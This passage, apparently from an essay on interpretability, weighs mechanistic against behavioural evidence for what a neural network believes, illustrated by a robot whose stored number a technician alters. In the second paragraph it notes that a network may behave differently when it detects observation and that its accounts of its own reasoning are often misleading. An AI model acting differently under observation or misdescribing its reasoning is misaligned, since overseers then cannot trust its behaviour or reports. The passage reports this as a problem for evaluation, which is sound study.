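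This is close to Wentworth's idea of gears, since an explanation of this kind makes claims about a network's insides that could turn out to be false. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the approach can succeed only if people can understand the procedures that networks learn, an assumption they call a conjecture. They also accept that some networks have just memorised answers or rely on collections of faulty rules, so there may be little explanation to find in those cases.

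Each side is right about a different question. Varied behaviour can show that a network treats a claim as a belief and not as a working assumption, but it can't distinguish the robot that calculates from the robot with the table. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a network may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and that its descriptions of its own reasoning are often misleading. Both problems make a purely behavioural test less reliable.

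The robot shows how the two kinds of evidence can be combined. Suppose a technician opens it and finds the number 0.7 in its memory, which might be its estimate for the door or its battery charge. The technician changes the number to 0.3 and gives the robot the same goals as before. If it now changes from red to blue at 3 instead of 7, the robot was using the number to choose a lamp. To find out whether it believes that the button works 70% of the time, the technician should restore the number, give the robot other tasks that involve the door, and let it watch the button fail twenty times in a row.
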